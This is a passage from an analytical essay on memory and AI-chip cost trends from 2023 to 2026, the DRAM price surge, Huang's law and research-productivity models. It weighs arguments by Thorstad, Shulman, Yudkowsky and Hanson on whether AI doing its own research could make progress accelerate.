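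Engineers therefore have to make the capacitor narrower without reducing its capacity. It stores charge on its walls, so they make it taller. Capacitors are now about 1,000 nm tall and a few tens of nanometres wide at most, and their height-to-width ratio is approaching 100 to 1. To double the density again with the same materials, a manufacturer would have to cut the width by 30% and raise the height by 40% to keep the same wall area, which would double the ratio to about 200 to 1. The factory would have to etch billions of straight holes of that shape without letting any two touch, then line each one with several flawless layers a few nanometres thick. The sense amplifiers have to shrink as well, and smaller ones detect faint signals less reliably.

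When DRAM density was growing fastest, it doubled every 18 months, or rose about a hundredfold per decade. Logic overtook DRAM around the turn of the century, and over the decade to 2024 DRAM density only doubled. Its annual growth fell from about 59% to 7%, while the density of TSMC's logic still grew 16% a year even after 7 nm.

Recent progress may be somewhat faster than the ten-year average. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, report that Samsung's newest process, 1c, gets about 70% more bits from a wafer than 1a, which is two generations older, if yields are equal. If a generation takes two years, that is about 14% a year.

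### Stacking chips, and what 3D DRAM would change

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies AI chips with the large amount of data they need every second. Manufacturers stack eight or twelve DRAM chips, connect them with wires that run straight through the silicon, and place the stack beside the processor in one package. A stack can transfer 1,024 bits at once, or 2,048 in the new HBM4 generation, while a chip of low-power phone memory transfers 16.

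Stacking puts more memory next to the processor but does not shrink the memory cells. The vertical wires take up so much room that an HBM chip is about twice the size of an ordinary DRAM chip of the same capacity. In 2024, HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory and accounted for about half the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100.

Even HBM is falling behind the processors. Raghu Sreeramaneni of the memory maker Micron, quoted in the newsletter Fireside Alpha, says computing speed grows about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth only about twofold. At those rates, the data a chip can fetch per calculation falls by almost 90% in ten years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall, and Leitl was complaining about it in 1996. Because of it, a chip's rated operations per second can overstate how much useful work it does.

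Manufacturers' next step for DRAM is to stand each transistor upright beneath its capacitor, which would cut the area of a cell by a third. Samsung's roadmap labels this "3D", but the cells would still lie in a single layer. The gain would be a one-off, because the new layout is the smallest possible for a cell where two sets of wires cross. After that, only thinner wires could make single-layer cells smaller.

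True 3D DRAM would have many layers of cells in one chip, with the capacitors lying on their sides. Manufacturers could then raise density by adding layers, without etching ever narrower holes for upright capacitors. Going from 16 layers to 32 would double the density. Flash memory, which stores files in phones and data centres, made a similar move to stacked cells in the 2010s.

Kurzweil expects this sort of replacement when an old method runs out, and it could raise the growth rate of DRAM density for some years. But it would not guarantee exponential growth, because if engineers add the same number of layers every year, the percentage growth rate falls. Each layer also needs more processing, so cost per bit would fall more slowly than density rises.

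### How far prices rose

Slow improvement in density cannot by itself explain the surge in memory prices from late 2025. DRAM makers' revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of that year, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). A year later it was $192.6 billion, according to a TrendForce figure reported in 박's Korean news article *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, puts the rise over the year at 369%, to nearly $200 billion.

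If DRAM shipments grew by about 24% between the two quarters, the 369% rise in revenue means that revenue per bit rose about 3.8-fold. That growth rate is Counterpoint's forecast for DRAM output for the full year, according to SemiMedia. Some news reports set the 369% beside a 4% rise in shipments, which seems to imply that revenue per bit rose 4.5-fold, but the 4% compares shipments with the previous quarter, as Souissi (2026) makes clear in *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %*.

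The revenue and shipment figures for flash are easier to compare because they cover the same twelve months. Choi (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* that revenue rose by around 400% and shipments by 14%, so the average price per bit was about 4.4 times what it had been a year earlier.

Prices rose even more for some buyers. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Most of the increase came early in the year. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93–98% in the first quarter alone, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

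AI companies caused much of the shortage, first by buying HBM, which uses about twice as much silicon per bit as standard DRAM and leaves less for other products. They then began to need more standard DRAM as well, because AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, rely heavily on general-purpose processors. Counterpoint estimates that AI data centres used to have four AI processors for each general-purpose one and now have two. Revenue from the standard DRAM used in servers and PCs rose by 500% over the year, while HBM revenue about doubled.

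Manufacturers can't quickly make more memory when prices rise, because a new factory takes years to build and bring up to speed. Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Demand for memory grew much faster than anyone could add factories, and this delay is an example of the minimum time that Ord said would limit Solomonoff's feedback.

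Forecasters expect further but smaller increases. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives these forecasts for ordinary DRAM:

| Quarter | Expected rise in price over the quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

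Together these would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 19% and 51% above their level in the third quarter of 2026. But the outlook is unsettled, and less than two weeks earlier TrendForce had expected price increases to accelerate in early 2027. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to supply 30–50% less for two or three quarters, whereas TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in late 2026.

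Memory is also taking a growing share of data-centre budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total spending to grow by 50% in 2027. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% that year. That would be odd during a building boom, so the 68% may well be too high.

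### Dearer memory that costs less to make

TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) reports that memory selling prices were rising "while per-bit costs continue to fall". If manufacturers had become worse at making memory, their costs would have risen too. The report projects that DRAM makers will earn $1.6 trillion in operating profit on $2 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2028, an 80% margin.

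Flash prices support the same conclusion. Flash makers can add layers and do not depend on the DRAM capacitor, yet flash's price per bit rose at least as much. The surge is therefore very weak evidence that memory technology has slowed down. Historical density data are much better evidence, and they showed the slowdown years before prices rose.

Slower technical progress left buyers more exposed to a shortage. In *The Memory Wall*, Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM's price per bit fell tenfold over the last decade, whereas it had previously fallen tenfold every five years. Offsetting a fourfold price rise would take about six years of progress at the newer rate, compared with about three at the old one.

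A price rise lowers performance per dollar whatever its cause. Even before the shortage, DRAM could make up half the cost of an ordinary server. If the price of DRAM quadruples and nothing else changes, such a server costs 2.5 times as much, and its performance per dollar falls by 60%. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* (2026) found that suppliers were passing on the cost in the prices of Apple products, games consoles and the AI processors that Amazon rents out. Forecasts of when a given amount of computing will become affordable have to account for higher memory prices, at least for the next few years.

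### Earlier booms and how long to wait

Memory prices have surged before, and *Memory Mania* describes four earlier booms:

| Boom | Main source of new demand | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Windows PCs | Makers planned about 50 new factories, and prices fell by more than 60% |
| 2009–2010 | Smartphones and cloud computing | The price of one common chip fell 46% within months of its peak |
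| 2017–2018 | Servers | Makers expanded, cloud companies bought less, and a glut followed |
| 2020–2021 | Lockdowns, with many customers ordering two or three times over | Prices peaked in 2021 |

Such booms can easily look like changes in the rate of technical progress. They help explain why Flamm's DRAM prices fell so much faster after 1995, because a shortage before then gave way to a glut afterwards. From 1991 to 1998 as a whole, prices fell by 40% a year, almost exactly the rate of 1975–1985.

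The measured price decline still depends just as much on the dates chosen. *The Memory Wall* reports that 16-gigabit chips cost about $3 per gigabyte when they came into wide use around 2016, rose to nearly $5, and were back at about $3 by 2024. That is no net decline over eight years, although the same article reports a tenfold fall over roughly the last decade.

The current boom is much larger than the one of 2017–2018, when prices rose by about 90%. In February 2026, Bajarin's *Memory's $200B Inflection* forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 275–300% from 2025 through 2027, but they had already risen by roughly that much by the third quarter of 2026. The boom may also last longer. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that long-term contracts could dampen the usual swings. Some of these contracts cap prices, and TrendForce estimates that the caps cover about half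 of all purchases.

Most earlier booms turned down within one or two years, so a rise that began in 2025 is not yet unusually long. High prices through 2027 would not show whether this rise differs from earlier booms, because the main new factories will not be open by then. A reasonable test is whether memory still costs more per bit than in early 2025 after those factories have run for a year or two, around 2030. Comparing the next low point in prices with the last one would be a better test, since comparing a boom with a slump mostly measures the cycle.

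Even a lasting rise in prices might reflect market power rather than slower technical progress. Three companies still take almost 90% of DRAM revenue, whereas about twenty significant makers competed in the mid-1990s. Manufacturing cost per bit is a better measure of technical progress, and a sustained rise in that cost would be a real reversal.

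## 2016 to 2026: AI chips improve faster than the transistors in them

The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown much faster than one would expect from recent progress in transistors and memory. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on these chips bought about two and a half times as much computing power as at the start of 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development.

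AI chips are very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Many descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small cores that carry out the same operation on different data at once. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centres.

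### What a dollar buys

A chip's rated speed depends on how many binary digits, or bits, each number has. Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles the operations per second, so a maker can double the headline speed just by quoting a narrower format. Epoch corrects for this by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second by the width of the numbers. A chip that does either 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones gets the same score both ways. For each quarter, Epoch then calculates:

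performance per dollar = total of (operations per second × bits × chips sold) ÷ total of (price × chips sold)

Across 24 AI chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each, performance per dollar rose from 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years.

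Most of the growth came after mid-2024. Before then, while buyers spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch's method makes this pattern more abrupt. Epoch assigns nearly every chip a single price for its whole time on sale and lowers only the H100's, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The average therefore moves mainly when buyers switch to a different chip. Epoch also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but prices Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores almost six times as high per dollar as an H100. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would raise the average even if no chip had improved.

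### Has growth sped up?

Someone who looked only at the period since mid-2024 might conclude that progress had accelerated sharply. But the series has only 12 quarters, and the growth rate depends heavily on where the trend line starts. Refitting it to Epoch's quarterly figures gives these rates:

| First quarter included | Annual growth to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 49% |
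| First quarter of 2024 | 83% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 97% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 66% |

Blackwell chips already made up about 70% of spending by the third quarter of 2025, and performance per dollar rose by only about 2.5% in the fourth quarter. This pattern looks more like a step between chip generations than a lasting rise in the growth rate.

A longer comparison also suggests that growth in performance per dollar has not sped up. Nvidia launched the P100 in 2016. Its GB300, which began selling in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. That is growth of 49% a year over nine years, the same rate as in 2023–2025.

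The GB300's score also depends on the number format. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the P100 does 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and that the B300, the processor in a GB300, does 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. The B300 therefore does about 740 times as many operations, on numbers a quarter as wide. Measured as operations multiplied by bit width, the increase is about 185 times, close to Epoch's rounded figure.

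But the B300's 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations a second. The usual ratio is two, so the 4-bit format gives it an unusually high score. Measured by 8-bit speed, the B300 has about 120 times the P100's performance. Its performance per dollar is about 22 times as high, which is growth of 41% a year. The same change to Epoch's quarterly series lowers growth since 2023 from 49% to about 40% a year, with no growth in the last quarter.

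The 8-bit result is probably closer to what most buyers got in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the major AI companies widely use 8-bit formats. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, earlier formats took three to four years to become common. The think tank IFP judged the better chips of the H100's generation "highly competitive" with Blackwell on price-performance.

Older estimates of growth in performance per dollar are mostly lower:

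| Chips | Period | Number format | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 26 GPUs used in AI research | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Best-value GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
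| 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | adjusted for width | 49% | 1.7 years |

The estimates to 2021 come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis that counted each model once, regardless of sales, and included ordinary graphics cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues assembled data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs but left about a third out of the price analysis because they could not find reliable prices.

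The growth estimates in the table rise from 33% to 49%, but the kind of chip and the number format also change between rows. The two broad 32-bit estimates, 33% to 2021 and 31% to 2025, show no acceleration. The 16-bit estimate is higher partly because Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and for whole grids of them in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. That jump raises the average for the whole period even if growth was no faster afterwards. The 41% estimate is also inside the 90% interval around Epoch's 49%.

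Chips have improved faster than this before. Del Sozzo and colleagues took the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year and found that 16-bit performance rose 69% a year, a little less than the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s. The launch prices of those GPUs also rose 23% a year, whereas Intel's quality-adjusted prices fell steeply in the late 1990s.

AI chips have therefore improved several times faster than desktop processors did in the 2010s, when their performance per dollar grew by about 11.5% a year. This counts against the claim that computing as a whole has stalled, and it fits Kurzweil's expectation that a new approach takes over when an old one slows down. It doesn't support his second exponent, which requires doubling times to keep shrinking.

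### Rents went up in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49% a year as the current growth rate of performance per dollar, but its data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. Epoch's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Its method would also miss much of the effect, because it doesn't capture later price increases for any chip it assigns a single fixed price. If sellers raised prices by 25%, performance per dollar would fall by a fifth, cancelling about seven months of growth at 49% a year.

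The best evidence for 2026 comes from companies that rent out chips by the hour. In the spring, the rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, according to figures from the investor Tunguz. At the higher price, a dollar bought less than half as much computing from the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

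*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks advertised rents for 17 GPU models at 75 providers. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but this overstates the increase because the group now includes the expensive B300, which did not exist in 2024. The more informative median, for chips launched from 2020 to 2023, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, although rents normally fall as chips age.

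Rents also cover electricity, buildings and the provider's profit, so they can rise much faster than the price of the chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The surge in rents is therefore weak evidence about technical progress. But a forecast based on what users pay for computing cannot simply extend the 2023–2025 trend through 2026.

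### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running AI models had risen a thousandfold in ten years. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* calls this Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law has several versions, including a 25-fold gain every five years and, in one from 2024, a thousandfold gain in eight years.

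Dally split the gain into factors that multiply together. The ten-year figures come from NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) and the twelve-year ones from Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*:

| Source of the gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 | Doublings over twelve years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× | 5.0 |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 3.6 |
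| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| More silicon per GPU | – | 2× | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000× | 4,800× | 12.2 |

The manufacturing process accounted for only 1.6 of the 12.2 doublings, a gain of about 10% a year. This probably understates the role of smaller transistors, because logic density rose about ninefold between 28 nm and 5 nm, and designers needed many of the extra transistors for the specialised circuits that Dally counts separately. Still, most of the gain came from using transistors differently.

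**Number formats.** Dally credits a 32-fold gain to number formats that became only eight times narrower, going from 32 bits to 4. The gain can exceed the narrowing because shorter numbers take disproportionately less work to multiply. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by hand takes 64 single-digit multiplications, but two four-digit numbers take only 16, and circuits save work in a similar way. Narrower numbers also take less memory and less time to move.

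A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. AI models can work with so few partly because each small group of numbers shares a scaling factor, which adjusts the 16 values to the size of the numbers in the group. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep getting narrower, and they object to Huang's law because it mixes formats. Its 2024 version compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200, which implies growth of 138% a year, about double their own estimates.

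The end of this trend would affect Epoch's adjusted measure less, because that measure doesn't rise when a chip does only twice as many operations on numbers half as wide. It does rise when halving the width more than doubles the speed, as it did with the GB300.

**Specialised instructions.** Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. By Dally's figures, this overhead takes 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5, so about 95% of the energy goes on overhead. Nvidia reduced that share with the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies grids of numbers on a single instruction. The first version did 64 multiply-and-adds in each clock cycle. In a later version, the arithmetic for each instruction takes 160 picojoules and the overhead still takes 30, so overhead is 16% of the total.

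This gain cannot be repeated, because even if engineers removed all the remaining overhead, chips would do only about 19% more arithmetic with the same energy. Dally's factor for instructions was 12.5 in both years, so it contributed nothing to the improvement from the H100 to the B200.

**Skipping zeros.** If at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip the zeros and run twice as fast. Only models with that pattern benefit, and Epoch doesn't count the gain. Designers could get a larger gain from patterns with more zeros, if the models still worked well.

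Some of the improvement comes from using more silicon. The B200 joins two chips, each as large as the printing equipment allows, and software treats them as one GPU. Nvidia can join still more chips, but twice the silicon costs about twice as much to make, so adding silicon does little for performance per dollar.

The B200's 4.8-fold advantage over the H100 is therefore the product of a twofold gain from the 4-bit format, a twofold gain from a second piece of silicon and a 1.2-fold gain from better manufacturing, which is the only one of the three that Moore's law describes.

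Dally expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving data less. He expects a further 10-fold to 100-fold gain from better AI models, which is software progress. If the whole tenfold hardware gain went into performance per dollar, it would sustain growth of 49% a year for just under six years. Anyone who extends the trend for several decades assumes that engineers will find new methods after that. They may well, as they have before, but the past growth rate doesn't show what those methods would be.

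Peak speed also doesn't reflect the memory wall, the limit that slow memory puts on a chip's actual performance. Across the Nvidia chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar by 8%.

### More chips and better chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from under five months to nine. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but considers them statistically insignificant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which succeed Blackwell and had no recorded sales by the end of July 2026.

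The yearly totals in Epoch's price-performance data show how much of the growth came from spending and how much from better value:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold, in millions of H100s | 1.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 |
| Growth in computing power sold | – | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Growth in spending, constant dollars | – | 3.1× | 1.6× |
| Growth in performance per dollar | – | 1.23× | 1.91× |

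Growth slowed from 3.8-fold to 3.1-fold, yet the absolute gain in yearly sales jumped from 3.7 million H100s' worth to 10.6 million.

Epoch AI's exact figures are uncertain, and most of its intervals for individual chips and quarters span about a factor of two. Its data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, which slightly exaggerates growth in that year. Epoch AI also estimates that new capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025 when measured by 8-bit speed, which excludes the GB300's 4-bit advantage.

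In 2024, nearly all the growth came from higher spending. In 2025, better value contributed more than spending did because buyers moved to Blackwell. Two years are too few to establish a trend.

Counting chips overstates how much they have improved, because many of the newer "chips" contain two pieces of silicon and cost far more. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, the number of AI chips that Nvidia sold rose 2.6-fold and their total 8-bit computing power rose 6.9-fold, according to Epoch AI. The average chip was therefore 2.7 times as fast, so by this count better chips contributed slightly more to the growth than additional chips did. But Nvidia's customers spent 4.3 times as much, so computing power per dollar rose only 1.6-fold, or 27% a year.

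Shipments continued to grow in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, about half that of all AI chips sold in the third quarter of 2025.

The same page includes Epoch's index of how much work chips can do when running AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so peak speed understated the improvement, at least for this kind of work.

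Spending on AI chips must rise by about two-thirds a year for the total computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. If spending grew by two-thirds a year, it would reach about $800 billion a quarter by the end of 2030. If it levelled off instead, the computing power sold would grow only as fast as performance per dollar.

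## Rising research effort: the same data read as a brake and as fuel

Chip research has had to grow along with spending on chips. The companies that design chips, make them and supply the equipment now do many times as much research as in the early 1970s. For most of that time, the extra effort kept Moore's law on schedule without speeding it up. Some sceptics conclude that ideas for better chips are running out, so self-improving AI would slow down too. Some people who take a singularity seriously use the same figures as their best evidence that progress could accelerate.

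### Eighteen times the researchers for the same growth rate

The figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares the growth of chip density between 1971 and 2014 with the research behind it. The paper adds up the research spending of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments and more than two dozen other chip and equipment makers, then divides the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. A company that spends $1 billion when such a worker earns $100,000 therefore counts as having 10,000 "effective" researchers, even if half the money goes on laboratory equipment.

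They found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity as the growth that each researcher sustains:

research productivity = growth rate of density ÷ number of effective researchers

The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. (The 35% is a continuously compounded rate. Compounded once a year, doubling every two years is 41%.)

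Growth per researcher fell, but the absolute gain per researcher did not. If density doubled every two years for 43 years, it rose about three-million-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre as one in 1971.

### Thorstad's pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives falling research productivity as one of five reasons to doubt the hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish near the surface are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. He also cites drug research and agriculture. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research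 by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet the growth of crop yields dropped by 15%.

Thorstad expects the same of AI that improves itself. Each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Even a small fall in productivity becomes very large after many rounds, and AI would need many rounds to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't think replacing human researchers with AI would solve this, because the fishing-out of ideas is "a feature of problems, not agents".

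That last step is only partly right. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) reviews explanations for falling research productivity that do concern the researchers. People have to learn more before they can do original work, so they start it later and specialise more narrowly. In very large fields, new ideas struggle to get noticed, and grant reviewers tend to mark down the most novel proposals. The last two explanations fit universities better than chip companies, which lose customers if they ignore a better process. But the growing burden of knowledge surely affects chip engineers, and Thorstad accepts it as a partial exception, because AI systems are good at handling large amounts of knowledge. Research productivity might therefore fall more slowly with AI researchers than it did with human ones.

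*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar lesson from chips. Engineers design chips with demanding software that runs better on better chips, yet this feedback loop has never caused runaway progress. Chip progress is slowing even though research spending has risen drastically.

### Twenty doublings of computing for four of effort

Neither argument compares the extra effort with the extra computing that it produced. Carl Shulman made that comparison in 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, he said, the computing that a dollar buys rose about a million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. A million-fold rise is 20 doublings, and an 18-fold rise is 4.2. Research returns, or r, are the ratio of the two:

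r = 20 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8

The growth rates give much the same answer, since density grew by 35% a year and effort by 7%.

If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a million-fold improvement in computing per dollar would let the same money run a million times as many of them, while the harder problems would require only 18 times as many. Each doubling of computing per dollar would double the research workforce, but the added difficulty would require only about a fifth of a doubling. The remaining growth in the workforce could make the next doubling come sooner.

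This is a good reply to the claim that falling productivity alone would make self-improvement fade. Thorstad is right that small declines compound, but on these figures the workforce compounds about five times as fast. Shulman added, though, that if chip progress needs other inputs that AI cannot supply, those eventually become bottlenecks.

### When growth speeds up

A standard equation for research makes the condition exact. Let A be the level of the technology, here computing per dollar, and R the research effort each year:

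dA/dt = c·A^(1−b)·R^l

The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is zero, the same effort always yields the same percentage growth. The number l measures what extra researchers add. If l is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = c·R^l ÷ A^b

For this to stay constant, R^l has to rise as fast as A^b. In terms of growth rates:

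growth rate of A = (l/b) × growth rate of R

So l/b equals r, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. With human researchers, the technology's growth rate depends on how fast companies expand their research.

If AI systems do the research and companies spend a fixed sum on computers to run them, R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = k·A:

growth rate of A = c·k^l·A^(l−b)

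If r is greater than 1 (l is greater than b), the growth rate now rises with the level of technology, and growth is hyperbolic with ε = l − b. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls. The table assumes that l = 1 and that the first doubling takes two years.

| r | b | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Successive doubling times, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
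| 5 | 0.2 | rises 74% | 2, 1.15, 0.66, 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.5 | rises 41% | 2, 1.41, 1, 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | no change | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | halves | 2, 4, 8, 16 |

With r = 5, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.7 years. In Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, where ideas never get harder to find, they take four years. The 18-fold rise in difficulty therefore changes the formula's result surprisingly little.

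But r determines only whether growth speeds up, not how quickly. If l is 0.4 and b is 0.08, r is still 5, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 25%, and the doublings take ten years in all. We can't distinguish these cases using only the ratio of 20 doublings to 4.2.

### How a slowing industry can still have high returns

Suppose r is 5, with l = 1, and the research workforce grows by 7% a year, so that the technology grows by 35% a year. If companies then stop expanding the workforce, growth falls to 21% after ten years and 11% after thirty, and keeps falling towards zero. This happens with r still at 5, though someone who looked only at the technology would see a field running out of ideas. With the same r, growth would start to accelerate if AI systems took over the research and ran on the improved chips.

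Conversely, if r is 0.5 and the workforce grows by 70% a year, the technology also grows by 35%, as fast as chips did in their best decades. But growth would fade if AI then replaced the researchers on a fixed budget.

The falling growth rate of transistor density is therefore weak evidence about r unless one knows how research effort changed over the same years. Whenever ideas get harder to find, steady progress needs exponentially growing effort, whether r is 0.5 or 5, so one of the tests in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* doesn't work. The essay proposes that if AI progress continues only because research spending grows exponentially, this counts against a runaway. The test would need to compare the growth rate of progress with that of research effort.

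### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

This comparison predates the study by Bloom and colleagues. Shulman did an early version with data from Intel and other large chipmakers, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the same point that Intel invested exponentially more money and researcher-hours in each generation of processors, but computing power doubled in less time than the investment did. Yudkowsky credits Shulman with the observation that Intel would presumably employ 343 million people if its staff had grown as fast as its chips improved.

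Yudkowsky wanted to replace trends over time with a model of their causes. In 2001 he had asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should produce a faster one. He wrote that if minds ran a million times as fast as ours, all the thinking time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing would pass in about 21 hours, and it would be odd if their next generation of chips still took a year and a half.

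The economist Robin Hanson distrusted this sort of reasoning and had argued about it with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Hanson preferred the outside view, which predicts a new case from the record of similar ones and ignores its details. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps to faster growth, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that another might bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. He thought new abstractions should first prove useful where data are plentiful, and that "difficulty" and "optimisation power" had not. Yudkowsky replied that people who take the outside view each pick a different set of similar cases, as Kurzweil did with Moore's law and Hanson with farming and industry.

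Hanson's demand for measurement was reasonable, and Bloom and colleagues partly met it, because their measure of research productivity is also a measure of difficulty. It supports Yudkowsky's main point about chips, but not his claim that any regular curve of rising difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could achieve only slower-than-exponential progress. That would be true if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But it grew exponentially, and a growing workforce can sustain exponential progress even when r is below 1. The steady record of Moore's law is therefore not enough to support his case without the data on research effort.

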